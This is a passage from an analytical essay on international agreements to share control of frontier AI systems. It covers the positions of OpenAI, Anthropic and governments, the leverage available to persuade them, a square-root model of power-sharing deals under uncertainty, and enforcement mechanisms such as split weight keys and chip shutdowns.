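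However, OpenAI wants countries and companies to keep competing below the limit, with each in charge of its own systems. Altman said in August that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, but also about people who want to give up "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes the second remark as a reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman's fear of concentration is a reason to keep several companies competing, but he has not used it to argue that OpenAI should give outsiders a vote.

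Amodei supports stricter oversight but also wants to keep the American lead. In September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead or commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep export controls on chips.

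A government that can block a training run takes some exclusive control away from the company. Under Amodei's plan, that government would be the American one, so other countries would be no better off than before. His position also implies high enmity towards China, in the race model's sense, because he treats a Chinese victory as close to a disaster.

Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow down. It is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors of a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader most, as the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica benefited the countries that already had them. That doesn't make slower development a bad idea, and Amodei may well be sincere.

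In the repeated game, a developer that expects a safe outcome expects a larger prize from winning alone, so Amodei's confidence about safety matters too. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it.

| Party | Public position on human control or pace | Public position on sharing control of its own systems |
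|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call | Human control, mandatory testing, perhaps a new institution | None |
| US government | Voluntary company controls; talks with China | Rejects international control |
| Chinese government | Human control and wider benefits | Says major countries should not own AI, but has made no specific offer |
| British government | A compact on oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None |
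| OpenAI | Shared limits on capability | Wants companies and countries to keep competing |
| Anthropic | Laws on testing, evaluators and pace | Would accept domestic oversight but wants to preserve the American lead |

Human control of AI now has considerable support, and slower development has some, but no leading party has publicly offered to give up exclusive control of its own frontier systems. Of the proposals in the table, shared limits on capability come closest to this, because they would at least restrict how much power exclusive control could bring.

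### What might persuade them

A government that signs can force its companies to comply by fining them, withdrawing their licences or prosecuting their executives. The companies' views matter mainly because they can lobby the government or move abroad. Nobody can compel the United States or China in this way, so they would need reasons to join.

Countries without frontier developers could use access to their markets as leverage. Aguirre suggests that governments exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and they could add a condition about shared control. Suppose a company earns $200 billion a year, half of it from countries that adopt the condition. Exclusion would cost it $100 billion a year. But those countries would also lose the best AI systems while their competitors kept them, so each would be tempted to make an exception. The threat also weakens as the expected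 gains from superintelligence grow, because a project that expects to dominate the world economy can forgo a year of foreign subscription revenue.

The United States could instead reward others with access. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models (*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). The scheme might persuade allies to accept common safety rules, but it would not give them control.

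The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have the most leverage, but it works slowly. If a country's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, a complete cut-off leaves it with half the planned stock after one year and an eighth after three. That might deter a government planning a long race, but it would do little to deter one that already had enough chips and needed only four more months. The suppliers also depend on American military protection, so they would find it hard to threaten the United States.

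Access to more chips would give China a powerful reason to join. The United States could relax its export controls in return for membership and inspections, but China could take the chips and then defect. Chips that work only while both sides approve would reduce that risk, but engineers have not yet built any that could resist tampering by a great power. Amodei's plan to keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation avoids the risk, but it also gives up the best incentive the United States can offer.

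Money is a more promising incentive for companies than for governments, because most shareholders want profits and have little use for command of a superintelligent system. They might accept a rule that left investors with 90% of the profits and required outside consent for major decisions, at least if it also bound their competitors. Founders who hold special voting shares would give up more than other shareholders. A share of someone else's revenue is a poor substitute for military safety for the American and Chinese governments.

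Each government would want a guarantee that the others will not use superintelligence against it. MacAskill's draft treaty includes such a promise, but a promise from a state with overwhelming power gives the others little security if no one can enforce it. They would be more secure if they held a key to the model weights, hosted chips on their own territory, or shared control of a shutdown mechanism. The leading state would also want assurances, particularly that its rivals had stopped their secret projects.

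A guarantee is also the incentive most likely to interest the leader, because a strong lead does not remove the risks of sabotage, theft and accidents caused by haste. An agreement that reduced all three might be worth more to the American government than a few extra months' lead. But the government probably has to believe in those risks first, and in his speech at the UN Trump compared warnings about AI to failed predictions about climate change.

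### Signing before the winner is known

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that uncertainty about who will win makes an agreement to share attractive as insurance. This reason weakens quickly as one side becomes more likely to win. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for all the power that superintelligence brings, and the loser gets none. Suppose also that the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, so four times as much power is only twice as valuable. Winning 100% is then worth 10 and a half share is worth about 7, so the leader does better on average by competing if its chance of winning is above about 70%.

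Suppose two rivals compete for all the power, and each values a share of it at the square root of its percentage. If each has a 50% chance of winning, competing is worth 5 on average, so both prefer an equal split, which is worth about 7.1. A leader with an 80% chance expects 8 from competing, so it would need at least 64% of the power to agree.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the follower would accept | Leader's smallest share if the race also has a 20% chance of disaster |
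|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 41% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 58% |

A deal is possible in every row, because the two minimum shares never add up to more than 100%. But the leader will reject an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 71%, or about 88% if the race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. Delay therefore tends to make the terms less equal before it makes agreement impossible. A very unequal deal would satisfy both sides but defeat the principle, because a leader with 90% of the votes has exclusive control for most purposes.

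Both sides may also think they are winning. If the American and Chinese governments each put their own chances at 75%, each would demand at least 56% of the total, so no deal would be possible. If there were also a 20% chance of disaster, each would accept 36%, and they could agree despite their overconfidence.

In late 2026, American frontier companies have a stronger reason to sign early than countries do, provided competition law allows it. The companies are usually a few months apart, so none of them can be very sure of winning, while the United States as a whole is ahead of China. An agreement among American companies would stop any one of them from gaining sole control, but the American government could still take over all of them.

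Signing early does little to bind states and firms if they leave the terms for later. The United States voted in 1970 to make the seabed a common heritage, before anyone had defined the term, and rejected the detailed rules twelve years later. Signing early also protects each party in case a rival gains control of superintelligence first. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs that protection and can refuse to give the others what it promised.

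To hold the winner to the agreement, the parties would have to give up things of value before they knew who would win. They could put half of the shared project's chips in other members' territory, divide the keys to the model weights, and let inspectors track new chips from the factory. The Baruch Plan let the leader make its concessions last. An AI agreement would need the leader to make some concessions at the start, while it could still hope that others would make similar ones.

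The parties would also have to plan for a member that leaves openly. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many leads in AI last no longer than three months, and a state could spend the notice period preparing its own training run. A longer notice period would not physically stop it. The other members would need to be able to lock the shared weights and shut down the chips on their own territory the day they received notice, so that the departing state kept only the people and machines it had at home.
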